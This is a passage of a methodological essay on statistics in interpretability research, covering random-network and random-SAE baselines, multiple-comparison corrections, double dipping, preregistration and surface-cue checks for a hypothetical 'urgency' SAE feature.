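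When a rotation *Q* is applied to the activations, the difference-in-means direction *d* rotates with them. Since (*Qd*)·(*Qx*) = *d*·*x*, it classifies the texts the same way as before, and so do most linear probes. A rotation therefore can't test the claim that a layer contains a direction for urgency. It can test claims about particular neurons or SAE features, because those stay fixed while the activations rotate. If the SAE yields an equally strong "urgency feature" from rotated activations, the strength of feature 9,041 is not evidence that the SAE learned a feature for urgency.

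Some alignment occurs by chance. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.02 (1/√2,304). But the best match among 16,384 random directions has a cosine of about 0.09 with any given direction. A feature chosen for its alignment with the difference-in-means direction should therefore have a cosine well above 0.09.

Rotation can cause far too many SAE features to activate, or hardly any, because a language model's activations vary far more along some directions than others, and training adjusts the SAE's thresholds to that pattern. Researchers can avoid this by randomizing the SAE instead and matching its activity to the original. For such a control, Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, replaced an SAE's weights with random ones and tuned the threshold until about 25 features were active at a time, as in the trained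 version.

### Reinitialized networks

The baseline that takes the most compute replaces the model's learned weights with random ones and repeats the whole analysis. The researcher can randomize all the weights, but a common choice is to keep the token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer, and randomize everything after them. This tests whether the later layers add anything to the embeddings. Randomizing a single block tests that block's contribution, and using an early training checkpoint shows what was present before most of the learning.

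*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* ran film reviews through a BERT with random weights, and a simple probe predicted their sentiment better than chance. Correcting for multiple comparisons wouldn't remove this effect, because a random network does preserve some information from the text. The paper therefore compared trained models with 100 reinitialized ones in three further experiments.

The first study trained linear probes to predict sentiment from each layer of BERT, using 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none significantly beat probes on the random networks, although the gap between the trained and random networks grew in the later layers.

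This is weaker evidence against BERT than it seems. A network with random weights still gives each word its own vector, so the average of the vectors in a review roughly reflects which words the review contains, and words like "terrible" predict sentiment well. The random networks were in effect word-based sentiment classifiers, which are a strong baseline. The lack of a significant improvement over them also doesn't prove that the trained model is no better.

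With 500 sentences, only the middle layers of BERT beat the random networks on parts of speech, and they did so by much less than they beat a baseline that always guesses the most common tag.

The third experiment used Pythia-160M to repeat a well-known test for "world models", in which a probe predicts the latitude and longitude of a place from the activations on its name. The 100 random versions of the model kept its token embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates, and passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38% by the last layer. The final layers of the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the random versions, a gap that is so large because the random versions scored almost the same as each other. The trained layers improved the predictions only slightly.

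### When a random network is the wrong null

A trained and a random network can score equally well for different reasons. Hewitt and Liang tested an untrained network that took ELMo's word vectors as input. Neural-network probes predicted parts of speech with 97.1% accuracy from this network and 97.0% from the second layer of the trained ELMo, so training seems to have added nothing when judged by accuracy alone.

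But selectivity was 1.6 for the untrained network and 8.8 for the trained layer. Linear probes also had nearly equal accuracy on the two, but their selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer. Hewitt and Liang explain that word identity is easy to read from the untrained network, so a probe can predict each word's usual part of speech. Word identity is harder to read from ELMo's second layer, so a probe there must rely more on information the model computed from the sentence.

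*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that the BERT layers that failed to beat random networks in its experiments still contain information about parts of speech, because much of that information is already in the token embeddings and survives passing through random layers. The comparison therefore measures only what the trained model adds beyond a random one.

A reinitialized network is therefore a suitable null for the claim that a model has learned to compute urgency, but not for the claim that its activations contain information about urgency. Any random network with distinct token embeddings can separate "ten minutes" from "ten months". For the comparison to be informative, the researcher needs a contrast that words alone can't settle:

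- The contract can wait but the invoice cannot.
- The invoice can wait but the contract cannot.

Both sentences contain the same words and end with the same word. A probe can tell from the last token whether the contract is urgent only if the activations there depend on word order. A random network may preserve some information about that order, so it is still worth comparing against one.

### Sparse autoencoders trained on random networks

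If an experiment uses an SAE, the researcher has to train a new one for every random network in this baseline, because a random network's activations are very different from the trained model's. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

The trained Pythia models were compared with three random versions. The first redrew all the weights while preserving the mean and variance of each weight matrix, the second did the same but left the trained embeddings unchanged, and the third used Pythia's weights from before training. As a control, the trained model was given random noise in place of token embeddings, so the same token had a different vector each time it appeared.

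To score the features, a language model explained each of 100 features per SAE, then used the explanation to judge which highlighted words really activated the feature. For the largest model, SAEs from trained and random networks scored about the same, while the noise control scored close to chance. For the smallest model, SAEs from random networks scored lower than those from trained networks.

The features differed between trained and random models. One feature from a random version of the largest model had an explanation describing nouns for tasks, responsibilities and jobs, yet it activated on the word "tasks" in all three of its strongest examples. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models but stayed low in random ones, where many features responded to only one or a few tokens.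 Only the trained models had features that responded to a wide range of tokens and still matched their explanations.

In the urgency study, a feature that detects the word "now" could easily receive the explanation "words expressing urgency" and a high score. A convincing automatic label for feature 9,041 is therefore weak evidence that the feature responds to the concept of urgency.

Defenders of SAEs have reasonable answers. Heap and colleagues say they aren't claiming that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models. They changed their paper's title from *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* to one that identifies the metrics as the problem. They also cite two earlier studies in which trained networks clearly outperformed random ones, one on single-layer language models and one on models of chess games. According to a commenter in the forum thread *Can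 somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, SAE researchers including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks accepted the results but attributed them partly to the automatic explanation method.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Researchers can also leave the language model intact and randomize part of the SAE. The encoder determines when each feature is active, and the decoder contains the direction that each feature contributes to the rebuilt activation. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained one version with the encoder frozen at random values and another with the decoder frozen at random values. In a third version, the decoder directions could change during training, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

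The results below are for one type of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three training runs. The probing test picks the feature whose mean activation differs most between examples with and without a concept, much as the urgency study does. It then measures how well that feature alone predicts the concept, where random guessing would score 0.50. In the editing test, the researchers change features to alter one fact about an entity, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

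| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one feature | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, citing baseline scores of 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But the 0.69 and 0.73 come from different baselines, and no single baseline came close to the trained SAEs on every measure. Across three layers in two language models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, though often by surprisingly little.

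The baseline with the restricted decoder is also only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of up to √(1 − 0.8²), or 0.6, with a direction at right angles to that starting point. Random directions in this space typically have a cosine of only 0.02, so the decoder can still learn a lot. Still, when Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which caps the learned part at 0.31, the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

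Another possible defence is that the benchmarks are too noisy to show the advantage of trained SAEs. Chanin ran the same benchmarks repeatedly on one SAE and calculated that two single-run scores on the one-feature probing test must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between 0.72 and 0.69 is smaller, although averaging over three runs reduces the noise. A newer version of the test, with 113 datasets instead of five, can detect differences as small as 0.004 and would compare trained and random SAEs better. But if the benchmarks are this noisy, high scores on them are also poor evidence that SAEs work.

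A more direct defence is to check whether individual features reappear in SAEs trained from different random starting points. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random starting point. On average, a feature from one SAE had a close match in about 75% of the others. The features that nearly always reappeared accounted for most of the SAEs' ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. Those that almost never reappeared were more often detectors for word fragments or punctuation. If feature 9,041 has a match in a second SAE, it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run, although a detector for "now" could reappear just as reliably.

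Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Their probing result is the important one for the urgency study, because it shows that picking the best of tens of thousands of features gives a fairly good detector for many concepts even when the decoder or encoder is random. Finding such a detector is therefore weak evidence that the SAE learned the concept.

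### Objections to formal testing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many proposed improvements to interpretability methods, such as simpler probes and random baselines, are themselves statistical remedies, introduced one at a time. It is responding to researchers who believe that better methods will solve the problems it describes without extra statistics.

Null baselines don't single out one explanation, since several competing explanations may all beat them. In some studies, many incompatible explanations remained even after the researchers had selected for accuracy and simplicity, which counts against the view that simplicity can decide between them. Even if a network runs one particular algorithm, as some hold, the evidence still has to identify it.

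The paper argues that a test of usefulness can also produce false findings if it has no baseline. This is a response to pragmatists, who judge an explanation by whether it is useful and would accept a feature that lets engineers control urgency in a model's answers without further justification. In the editing results above, an SAE with decoder directions tied to random starting points did as well as a fully trained one. Successful editing therefore doesn't show that the SAE found the model's own concepts, though this may not matter to an engineer who only wants to edit facts.

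The objection about compute applies mainly to reinitialized networks. Several of the other baselines need at most one model run, and 20 draws are enough for a p-value below 0.05.

The paper exempts exploratory work and studies of how well people understand an explanation. The urgency study counts as exploratory as long as the researcher presents feature 9,041 as a candidate. If the researcher calls it "the urgency feature," that is a conclusion, and the exemption no longer applies.

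### Baselines for the urgency study

| Baseline | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Use all 4,096 combinations and repeat the search each time | The researcher picked the largest of 16,384 differences |
| Sham pairs | Use five contrasts with 12 pairs each | Any consistent change of wording produces a top feature |
| Random SAE encoder | Use 100 random encoders | The claim is about a feature the SAE learned |
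| Control task | Omit | The study doesn't train a probe |
| Reinitialized network | Omit | The claim isn't about what training added, and each network would need a new SAE |

The shuffled-label baseline comes first because it takes seconds to run. If the largest difference under shuffled labels often reaches 0.60, the researcher can stop there and collect more pairs.

Five sham contrasts are too few for a significant p-value, but they give a good idea of how large the top difference usually is. They should be of different kinds, for example two professions, two colours, two places, two foods and two first names. If one of them makes feature 9,041 rise as much as urgency does, "urgency" is the wrong name for the feature, whatever the p-value.

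A random encoder is a better choice here than a rotation because the researcher can match its activity to the real SAE's. Korznikov and colleagues drew some of their random directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the real activations. The researcher can do the same, then set each random feature's threshold and scale so that it is active as often and as strongly as a feature in the trained SAE. The researcher can then compare the top mean difference from each random encoder directly with 0.60. If five or more of the 100 random encoders reach 0.60, the p-value is at least 6/101, or 0.059, and the result gives little reason to credit the SAE's training.

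If the researcher later trains a classifier on the activations, the classifier will need held-out pairs and a control task. The control task could give each noun a random label, so that all sentences about contracts count as "urgent" and all sentences about invoices as "calm". If the classifier learns these labels as easily as real urgency, it is probably relying on memorizing words.

A claim that the model learned to compute urgency would require a comparison with reinitialized networks. The SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained took about 12 hours each on one high-end GPU, so training one for each of 20 random networks would take 240 hours at that rate, though a smaller SAE might train faster. Dropping the SAE for this test and comparing difference-in-means directions from the trained and random networks on held-out pairs would take much less compute. The words alone should not be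 enough to tell which item in a pair is urgent, as with the contract that can wait and the invoice that cannot.

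## Searching thousands of features

If all 16,384 features varied from pair to pair, independently of one another and of urgency, about eight would still differ in the same direction in all 12 pairs. The chance for a single feature is 2/2¹², or 1 in 2,048, and 16,384/2,048 = 8. In a sign-flip test, each of the eight would get the smallest p-value that 12 pairs allow, 0.0005.

Real SAE features are zero in most sentences, and a feature active in only four pairs can't get a p-value below 0.125. If 500 features are active in every pair and the others in only a few, the expected number of perfect runs falls to 500/2,048, or about 0.24.

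### Filtering without looking at the labels

A researcher can drop rarely active features before testing, which leaves fewer comparisons to correct for. The filter must keep the same features if the urgent and calm sentences swap places. "Active in at least one sentence of at least ten pairs" meets this condition, but "active in most urgent sentences" fails it because it favours features that happened to be higher on the urgent side.

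A filter that uses the labels can undo the correction completely. Suppose all 16,384 features vary, and the researcher keeps the 100 with the most consistent differences. Correcting for 100 tests gives a cut-off of 0.05/100, or 0.0005. The eight chance features have p-values of 0.00049, so they all pass. If the researcher had chosen 100 features without using the labels, the expected number of such false positives would be 100/2,048, or about 0.05.

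### Four corrections

The table shows invented p-values for ten features, sorted from smallest to largest. Six are below 0.05.

| Rank | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off | Cut-off for dependent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | 0.010 |
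| 7 | 0.21 | 0.035 | 0.012 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.040 | 0.014 |
| 9 | 0.55 | 0.045 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.050 | 0.017 |

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a cut-off of 0.005 for every feature. Two features pass this cut-off. The correction keeps the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive, at or below 5%, regardless of how the tests depend on one another.

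The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of reported findings that are false. The researcher multiplies the Bonferroni cut-off by each feature's rank to get that feature's cut-off, then finds the last row in which the p-value is within its cut-off. Here that is rank 5, so the researcher reports the top five features, including rank 4 even though it misses its own cut-off.

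The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence. In 2001, Yoav Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli published a version that holds under any dependence. For the ten tests in this example, it divides every cut-off by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10, or 2.93. Only the top feature passes, and the procedure is stricter here than Bonferroni. For 16,384 tests, the divisor is 10.3.

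An FDR of 5% applies to a list of findings as a whole, so it suits a researcher who reports 20 candidate features and can tolerate one mistake among them. The family-wise error rate is the better standard for a claim about a single feature, such as the claim that feature 9,041 is "the urgency feature."

The maximum-statistic permutation test also controls the family-wise error rate, but it works from the differences themselves:

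1. Calculate the mean difference for every feature.
2. Swap the two sides of some pairs, making the same swaps for all features, and calculate the means again.
3. Record the largest mean difference of any feature, ignoring its sign.
4. Repeat this for all 4,096 combinations of swaps.
5. For each feature, count the combinations in which the recorded maximum is at least as large as the feature's real difference, and divide by 4,096.

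Making the same swaps for all features preserves the correlations between them. If ten features were identical, a Bonferroni correction would still multiply their p-values by ten. The permutation test would make no correction, because the largest of ten identical differences is the same as any one of them.

Feature 9,041 reaches a mean difference of 0.60 in 12 of the 4,096 combinations. If 20 independent features had differences of similar size, at least one would reach 0.60 in about 6% of combinations; with 500 such features, the figure would be about 77%. The corrected p-value therefore depends on how many features vary as much as feature 9,041 does, and features with tiny values have little effect on it. But a few features with very large values can hide a smaller, more consistent one. Dividing each mean by its standard error reduces this problem.

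### How many pairs a search needs

A Bonferroni correction over 16,384 features requires a p-value of 0.000003 or less. With 19 pairs, the smallest p-value of a two-sided sign-flip test is 0.0000038, so even a feature that rises in every pair fails. A feature needs at least 20 pairs with nonzero differences to pass.

Having a realistic chance of passing takes more. The new cut-off lies 4.67 standard errors from zero, where the usual one lies 1.96. For a paired effect size of 1.0 and 80% power, the normal approximation gives

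*n* = (4.67 + 0.84)²/1.0² ≈ 30.

A *t*-test needs about 41 pairs, because estimating the standard deviation costs more when the cut-off is so extreme.

Even with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, 12 pairs are too few to search the full SAE. A feature with a p-value of 0.0005 passes only if at least 160 features have p-values that low. If a label-blind filter first reduces the search to 500 features, only five need p-values that low. Feature 9,041, which has a p-value of 0.003, would pass only if at least 30 of the 500 had p-values of 0.003 or lower.

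A search often covers more than features. A researcher who tests several layers and reports the best one has made comparisons at all of them, and the same applies to token positions and ways of scoring a difference. EEG researchers face this problem when they choose a time window after seeing the data. Bowman, Brooks and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking the circularity in circular analyses*, treat that choice as a multiple-comparisons problem and a likely cause of failed replications.

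| Search | Comparisons | Fewest pairs that can pass | Pairs for 80% power at an effect size of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One planned feature | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| 500 active features | 500 | 15 | 22 |
| All features in one layer | 16,384 | 20 | 30 |
| All features in 26 layers | 425,984 | 25 | 38 |
| The same with three token positions and two metrics | 2,555,904 | 27 | 42 |

The last column uses the normal approximation. The numbers grow slowly, so a researcher who writes 50 pairs can search widely. Bonferroni is also too strict here, because neighbouring layers have similar activations. The maximum-statistic test accounts for this similarity as long as each shuffle repeats the whole search, including layers and metrics that the researcher tried and abandoned.

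Passing a correction shows that a feature differs between the two sides. Showing that it differs more than any other feature is harder. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, prove a result about ranking attention heads by their average difference across pairs, and the argument also works for features. With *m* candidates and *n* independent pairs, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every estimated average is within

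*ν*√(2 ln(2*m*/δ)/*n*)

of its true value, where *ν* measures how widely the pair differences spread. If the true averages of the best and second-best candidates are more than twice this far apart, the best one will come first.

Suppose the gap is as large as *ν*. To guarantee a 95% chance of picking the right winner, the formula requires 78 pairs for the 384 heads of the model that Li and colleagues studied and 108 pairs for 16,384 features. Fewer may be enough in practice, since the bound covers the worst case. But 12 pairs are far too few to be confident that feature 9,041 truly ranks first.

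### Knockoffs

Knockoffs are another way to control the FDR. For each feature, the researcher generates an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but contains no extra information about the labels. A regression predicts the labels from the features and their copies together. Each feature's statistic *W* is the size of its coefficient minus the size of its copy's coefficient.

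If a feature adds nothing to the prediction, *W* is as likely to be +0.2 as −0.2. The number of features with *W* below −*t* therefore estimates how many of those above *t* are false. For a target FDR of *q*, the procedure chooses the smallest *t* that satisfies

(1 + number with *W* ≤ −*t*) / (number with *W* ≥ *t*) ≤ *q*.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied this procedure to sentiment in 4,096 sentences from film reviews, using an SAE with 32,768 features on Pythia-70M. Enkhbayar kept the 512 features with the highest average activity, without using the labels, and set the target at 10%. The procedure selected 129 features, so at most 11 of the 512 had a *W* at least as far below zero as the selection threshold was above it.

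The guarantee holds only if the copies follow the same joint distribution as the real features. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution with matching correlations. SAE features are never negative and are often exactly zero, whereas normal copies can be negative and are almost never zero. One of the three highest-ranked features was active in only 5.2% of sentences, so a normal copy of it would look very different. The true FDR could therefore be above or below 10%. Enkhbayar mentions the normal approximation in the abstract but says in the introduction that the method does not assume normality.

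Enkhbayar also concludes that about 75% of the 512 features carry no task-relevant signal. The procedure doesn't show this, because a relevant feature may miss the threshold if the test has low power or if a correlated feature already supplies the same information. The paper also calls the features with the most negative *W* misleading patterns, although half of all irrelevant features should have a negative *W* by chance.

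Knockoffs are a poor fit for the urgency study. Enkhbayar's method needs more sentences than features, and the study has only 24 sentences. The numerator in the formula is also at least 1, so at a 10% target it can't select fewer than ten features. This means it can support a list of candidates, but not a claim about a single feature.

### From a maximum difference to steering

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) used a maximum-statistic test on Qwen3-1.7B in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*. They had the model answer each of 20 open-ended prompts (such as "what fascinates you?") and 20 practical prompts (such as requests for recipes) 100 times. They then compared 1,633 open-ended answers that used words like "consciousness" and "existence" with 1,994 practical answers.

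Each of 200 permutations assigned the answers to groups at random. The largest mean difference among about 32,000 features averaged 1.43 across the permutations, and 95% of these maxima were between 0.60 and 3.34. With the real groups, the largest difference was 31.55. No permutation reached that value, so the p-value is 1/201, or just under 0.005.

The permutation test shuffled individual answers, although 100 answers shared each prompt and so weren't independent. Shuffling whole prompts would have produced larger null differences, but the observed difference is so large that it would probably still exceed them. The null hypothesis was that the model's activations are the same when it discusses consciousness as when it explains how to make soup, so rejecting it is unsurprising.

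Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen ranked features by a standardized score but tested the raw difference, because the standardized score tended to be higher for random groups than for the real ones. The feature with the largest raw difference ranked only 15th by standardized score. The top-ranked feature had a raw difference of 11.87, still far above the null values.

They then steered the model by adding multiples of a feature's direction to its activations. One highly ranked feature was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because the texts that activated it most strongly often included statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". If the label described the feature's effect, adding more of the direction should have produced more disclaimers, or at least no fewer.

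| Steering strength | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| −1,000 | 3.1% |
| −500 | 72.9% |
| 0 | 87.5% |
| +500 | 34.4% |
| +1,000 | 0% |

At +500, the model dropped most of its disclaimers and described itself as deep in contemplation. Only 12 of the 96 answers at this strength were free of repetitive phrasing, so this is partly the behaviour of a damaged model. In Gemma 2 2B, subtracting a similar feature lowered the disclaimer rate from 97% to 61%, and every answer used "we" for the speaker. This evidence is cleaner because about 89% of the answers showed no sign of damage.

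These results don't contradict the permutation test, which established only that features differ between two kinds of text.

### Measuring on the pairs that chose the feature

Neuroscientists faced similar problems earlier, because a brain scan divides the brain into tens of thousands of small cubes called voxels. *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, by Bennett, Baird and colleagues, compared a dead salmon's signal while it was shown photographs of people with its signal during rest, using a cut-off of 0.001 and no correction. One cluster of voxels in the brain cavity and another in the spinal column appeared to respond.

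Both clusters disappeared when they controlled the FDR or the family-wise error rate, even at a lenient threshold of 25%. Such corrections were already common, and 74% of the relevant articles published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had used one.

A correction reduces the number of false findings, but it doesn't correct the estimated sizes of the effects that survive. In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) noticed that many studies reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and personality measures. Because neither measurement is very reliable, they estimated that even a perfect underlying relationship would typically produce a correlation of no more than about 0.74.

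"Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience", later published under a different title, reports a survey that asked researchers how they had calculated the correlations in 55 articles. Researchers replied for 53 of the articles. In 28 cases, they had picked the voxels that correlated most strongly with the personality measure, then reported the correlation for those voxels from the same data.

Vul and colleagues showed how misleading this is by comparing the temperature on an Alaskan island with the prices of 3,315 stocks over ten trading days. The stocks they selected had an average correlation of −0.87 with the temperature. With so many stocks and so few days, some were bound to correlate strongly by chance.

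*Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009) replied that searching the whole brain for correlations is a valid single-step method of finding regions, and that plotting the results afterwards only describes them. This fairly defends the claim that a correlation exists, provided the search is properly corrected for multiple comparisons, but it doesn't make the plotted correlation an unbiased estimate.

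Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated but mainly blamed the combination of small samples and strict cut-offs. The same combination can inflate effect sizes in a search through SAE features. With 20 pairs, a *t*-test passes the Bonferroni cut-off for 16,384 features only if the observed paired effect size is at least 1.46. If the true effect size is 1.0, every significant estimate is at least 46% too high.

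Noise alone can produce even larger effects when there are fewer pairs. If the differences are normally distributed noise, the paired effect size multiplied by √*n* follows a *t* distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom. With ten pairs, an absolute effect size above 2 corresponds to an absolute *t* value above 6.32, which has a probability of 0.000137. Among 16,384 independent features, we would expect 2.2 such effects, and 89% of studies would contain at least one. The table gives the median size of the largest effect.

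| Pairs | Largest effect among 500 noise features | Largest effect among 16,384 noise features |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 0.84 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.43 |

Feature 9,041 has a paired effect size of 1.17. With 12 pairs and 500 active features, we would expect the largest effect to be about that size even if none of the features were related to urgency.

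Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, call the general problem "double dipping", which means using the same data both to select something and to analyze it. They found at least one clear case in 42% of 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They don't conclude that all these papers were wrong, because some of the distortions may have been small or irrelevant to the main claim.

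In their most useful example for interpretability, a classifier was trained to identify, from brain activity, which of two tasks people were performing while they looked at pictures of objects. Kriegeskorte and colleagues first used all the data to select voxels that differed between conditions, and only then divided the data into training and test sets. The classifier was more than 90% accurate, but it did equally well on random numbers. When they selected the voxels without using the test data, accuracy on the task fell to chance, though the classifier could still identify the category of the objects about 75% of the time.

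The same thing happens if a researcher selects the 20 most promising SAE features from all the pairs and then cross-validates a probe on those features. The test pairs helped determine which features the probe uses, even though it never trained on them.

Selecting features with one contrast and testing a different one on the same data can also produce false positives. In another simulation, Kriegeskorte and colleagues modelled a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B but not to D. They selected voxels by the difference between A and D, then compared A with B. They found a false positive in 20 of 100 runs at the 0.05 level, because the selection had favoured voxels whose response to A was higher by chance. In the crossed urgency items, choosing features by the difference between "now, ten minutes" and "back, ten months" would bias a later test of the urgency effect in the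 same way.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues warn that a test of the difference between two conditions can fail even when features are chosen by their average across both conditions. In a sign-flip test, an activity filter avoids this problem if it treats both sentences of a pair alike, because swapping the sentences then doesn't change which features the filter keeps.

### Splitting, cross-fitting or writing new pairs

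Testing the feature on held-out pairs avoids double dipping, and this is easy with plenty of data. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) selected features with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure on 7,063 prompts and measured their effects on 1,755 others.

Splitting only 12 pairs between choosing a feature and testing it makes finding the right feature much less likely. Suppose 500 features are active, but only one is related to urgency, with a true paired effect size of 1.0. If the researcher ranks the features by observed effect size, that feature comes first about 30% of the time with all 12 pairs, but only about 5% of the time with six. The researcher would therefore usually test the wrong feature on the six held-out pairs. With 30 pairs, the right feature would come first about 95% of the time.

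Cross-fitting uses the pairs more efficiently. The researcher chooses a feature on 11 pairs, measures it on the twelfth, and repeats this until every pair has been left out once, so each measurement comes from a pair that wasn't used to choose the feature. But the chosen feature may change from round to round, and the average then describes the selection procedure, not feature 9,041. The 12 measurements also aren't independent, because any two rounds use ten of the same pairs to choose a feature. To get a valid p-value, the researcher has to repeat the whole procedure with shuffled signs.

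| Approach | What the result describes | Main drawback with 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out split | The chosen feature | Six pairs rarely find the right feature |
| Cross-fitting | The procedure for choosing a feature | Different rounds may choose different features |
| Fresh pairs | The chosen feature | Someone has to write them |

Writing fresh pairs is usually the best option, since it takes an afternoon at most. Researchers can then use all 12 original pairs to choose the feature and the new pairs to test it in a single comparison at the ordinary 0.05 cut-off. Ten new pairs give 80% power to detect an effect size of 1.0, while a Bonferroni-corrected search needs about 41 pairs for the same power. The new pairs should use different wording from the old ones.

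Retesting a shortlist of top-ranked features is safer than retesting only the highest-ranked one. In the example with 500 active features, the true feature ranks in the top 20 about 85% of the time. Twenty fresh pairs then give about 80% power to confirm it, even with a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests.

### What to fix in writing beforehand

Fresh pairs lose much of their value if the researcher can still change the analysis after seeing the results, because small choices can matter as much as they did in Noël's 12 versions of one analysis. Preregistration, which means writing the plan down and dating it before collecting the data, removes this freedom. For the urgency study, the plan could say:

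- Feature 9,041 of this SAE, at this layer, is higher in urgent requests than in calm ones.
- A sentence's value is the feature's average over all tokens except the opening marker.
- The test uses 38 new pairs, each from a different template. This is enough to detect a mean difference of 0.3 under the cautious estimate of the standard deviation.
- Reviewers who don't know the hypothesis check the pairs, and the researcher replaces any that fail before running the model.
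- The test is a two-sided sign-flip test at 0.05, and the researcher reports the mean difference and its 95% confidence interval whatever they turn out to be.
- If the whole interval lies below 0.3, the researcher drops the name "urgency feature".
- Results for any other feature, layer or metric are exploratory.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's study shows the uses and limits of such a plan. After finding the feature that, when steered, changed the model's answers from disclaimers to contemplation, they wanted to know how common such switches were. They saved a rule for detecting them in a public code repository, then applied it to the 50 top-ranked features and 12,000 new answers. The rule flagged one feature, but its steered answers were strings of repeated words and punctuation.

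The rule also missed the switch that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen already knew about. It required the words typical of a feature to become rarer, but in this case they became more common. It also rejected text to which the unsteered model assigned low probability, and a real change of style produces such text. Preregistering the rule made its failure visible. They labelled the replacement analysis as post hoc and declined to estimate how common the switches are.

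## Checking whether a feature follows the concept or a surface cue

Fresh pairs and a corrected p-value can show that feature 9,041 really is higher in the urgent sentences, but not why. Suppose seven of the 12 urgent sentences contain the word "today" and none of the calm ones do. The expected mean difference is then

*β* + *γp*,

where *β* is the effect of urgency, *γ* is the effect of "today", and *p* is the share of pairs in which only the urgent sentence contains the word. If urgency has no effect and "today" raises the feature by 0.86, the mean difference is 0.86 × 7/12, or 0.5. More pairs in the same style don't change this number. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.51, the mean lies 3.4 standard errors from zero with 12 pairs and 34 with 1,200, although the only cause is a word.

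Five checks can expose a cue like this. The cheapest comes first:

1. Predict the label from words and length alone, without the model.
2. Put the suspected cue into texts that lack the concept.
3. Express the concept without the cue.
4. Paraphrase texts in which the feature is strongly active.
5. Repeat the comparison in a new format or on a new topic.

### Predicting the label without the model

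The usual text-only classifier counts the words in each text, gives less weight to words that appear in most texts (TF-IDF), and fits a simple model to the weighted counts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) accepts a probe as evidence of information inside the language model only if it beats both this classifier and a baseline that always guesses the more common label.

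Activation probes sometimes perform only slightly better than classifiers that see only the text. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a text-only classifier recognized sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.97, and activation probes scored only 0.01 to 0.08 higher. The gap is wider for sentiment, where *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports 0.97 with activations and 0.83 with word counts, which can't handle phrases like "not bad". *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) studied a concept close to urgency and found that word statistics did significantly worse than a probe on new datasets.

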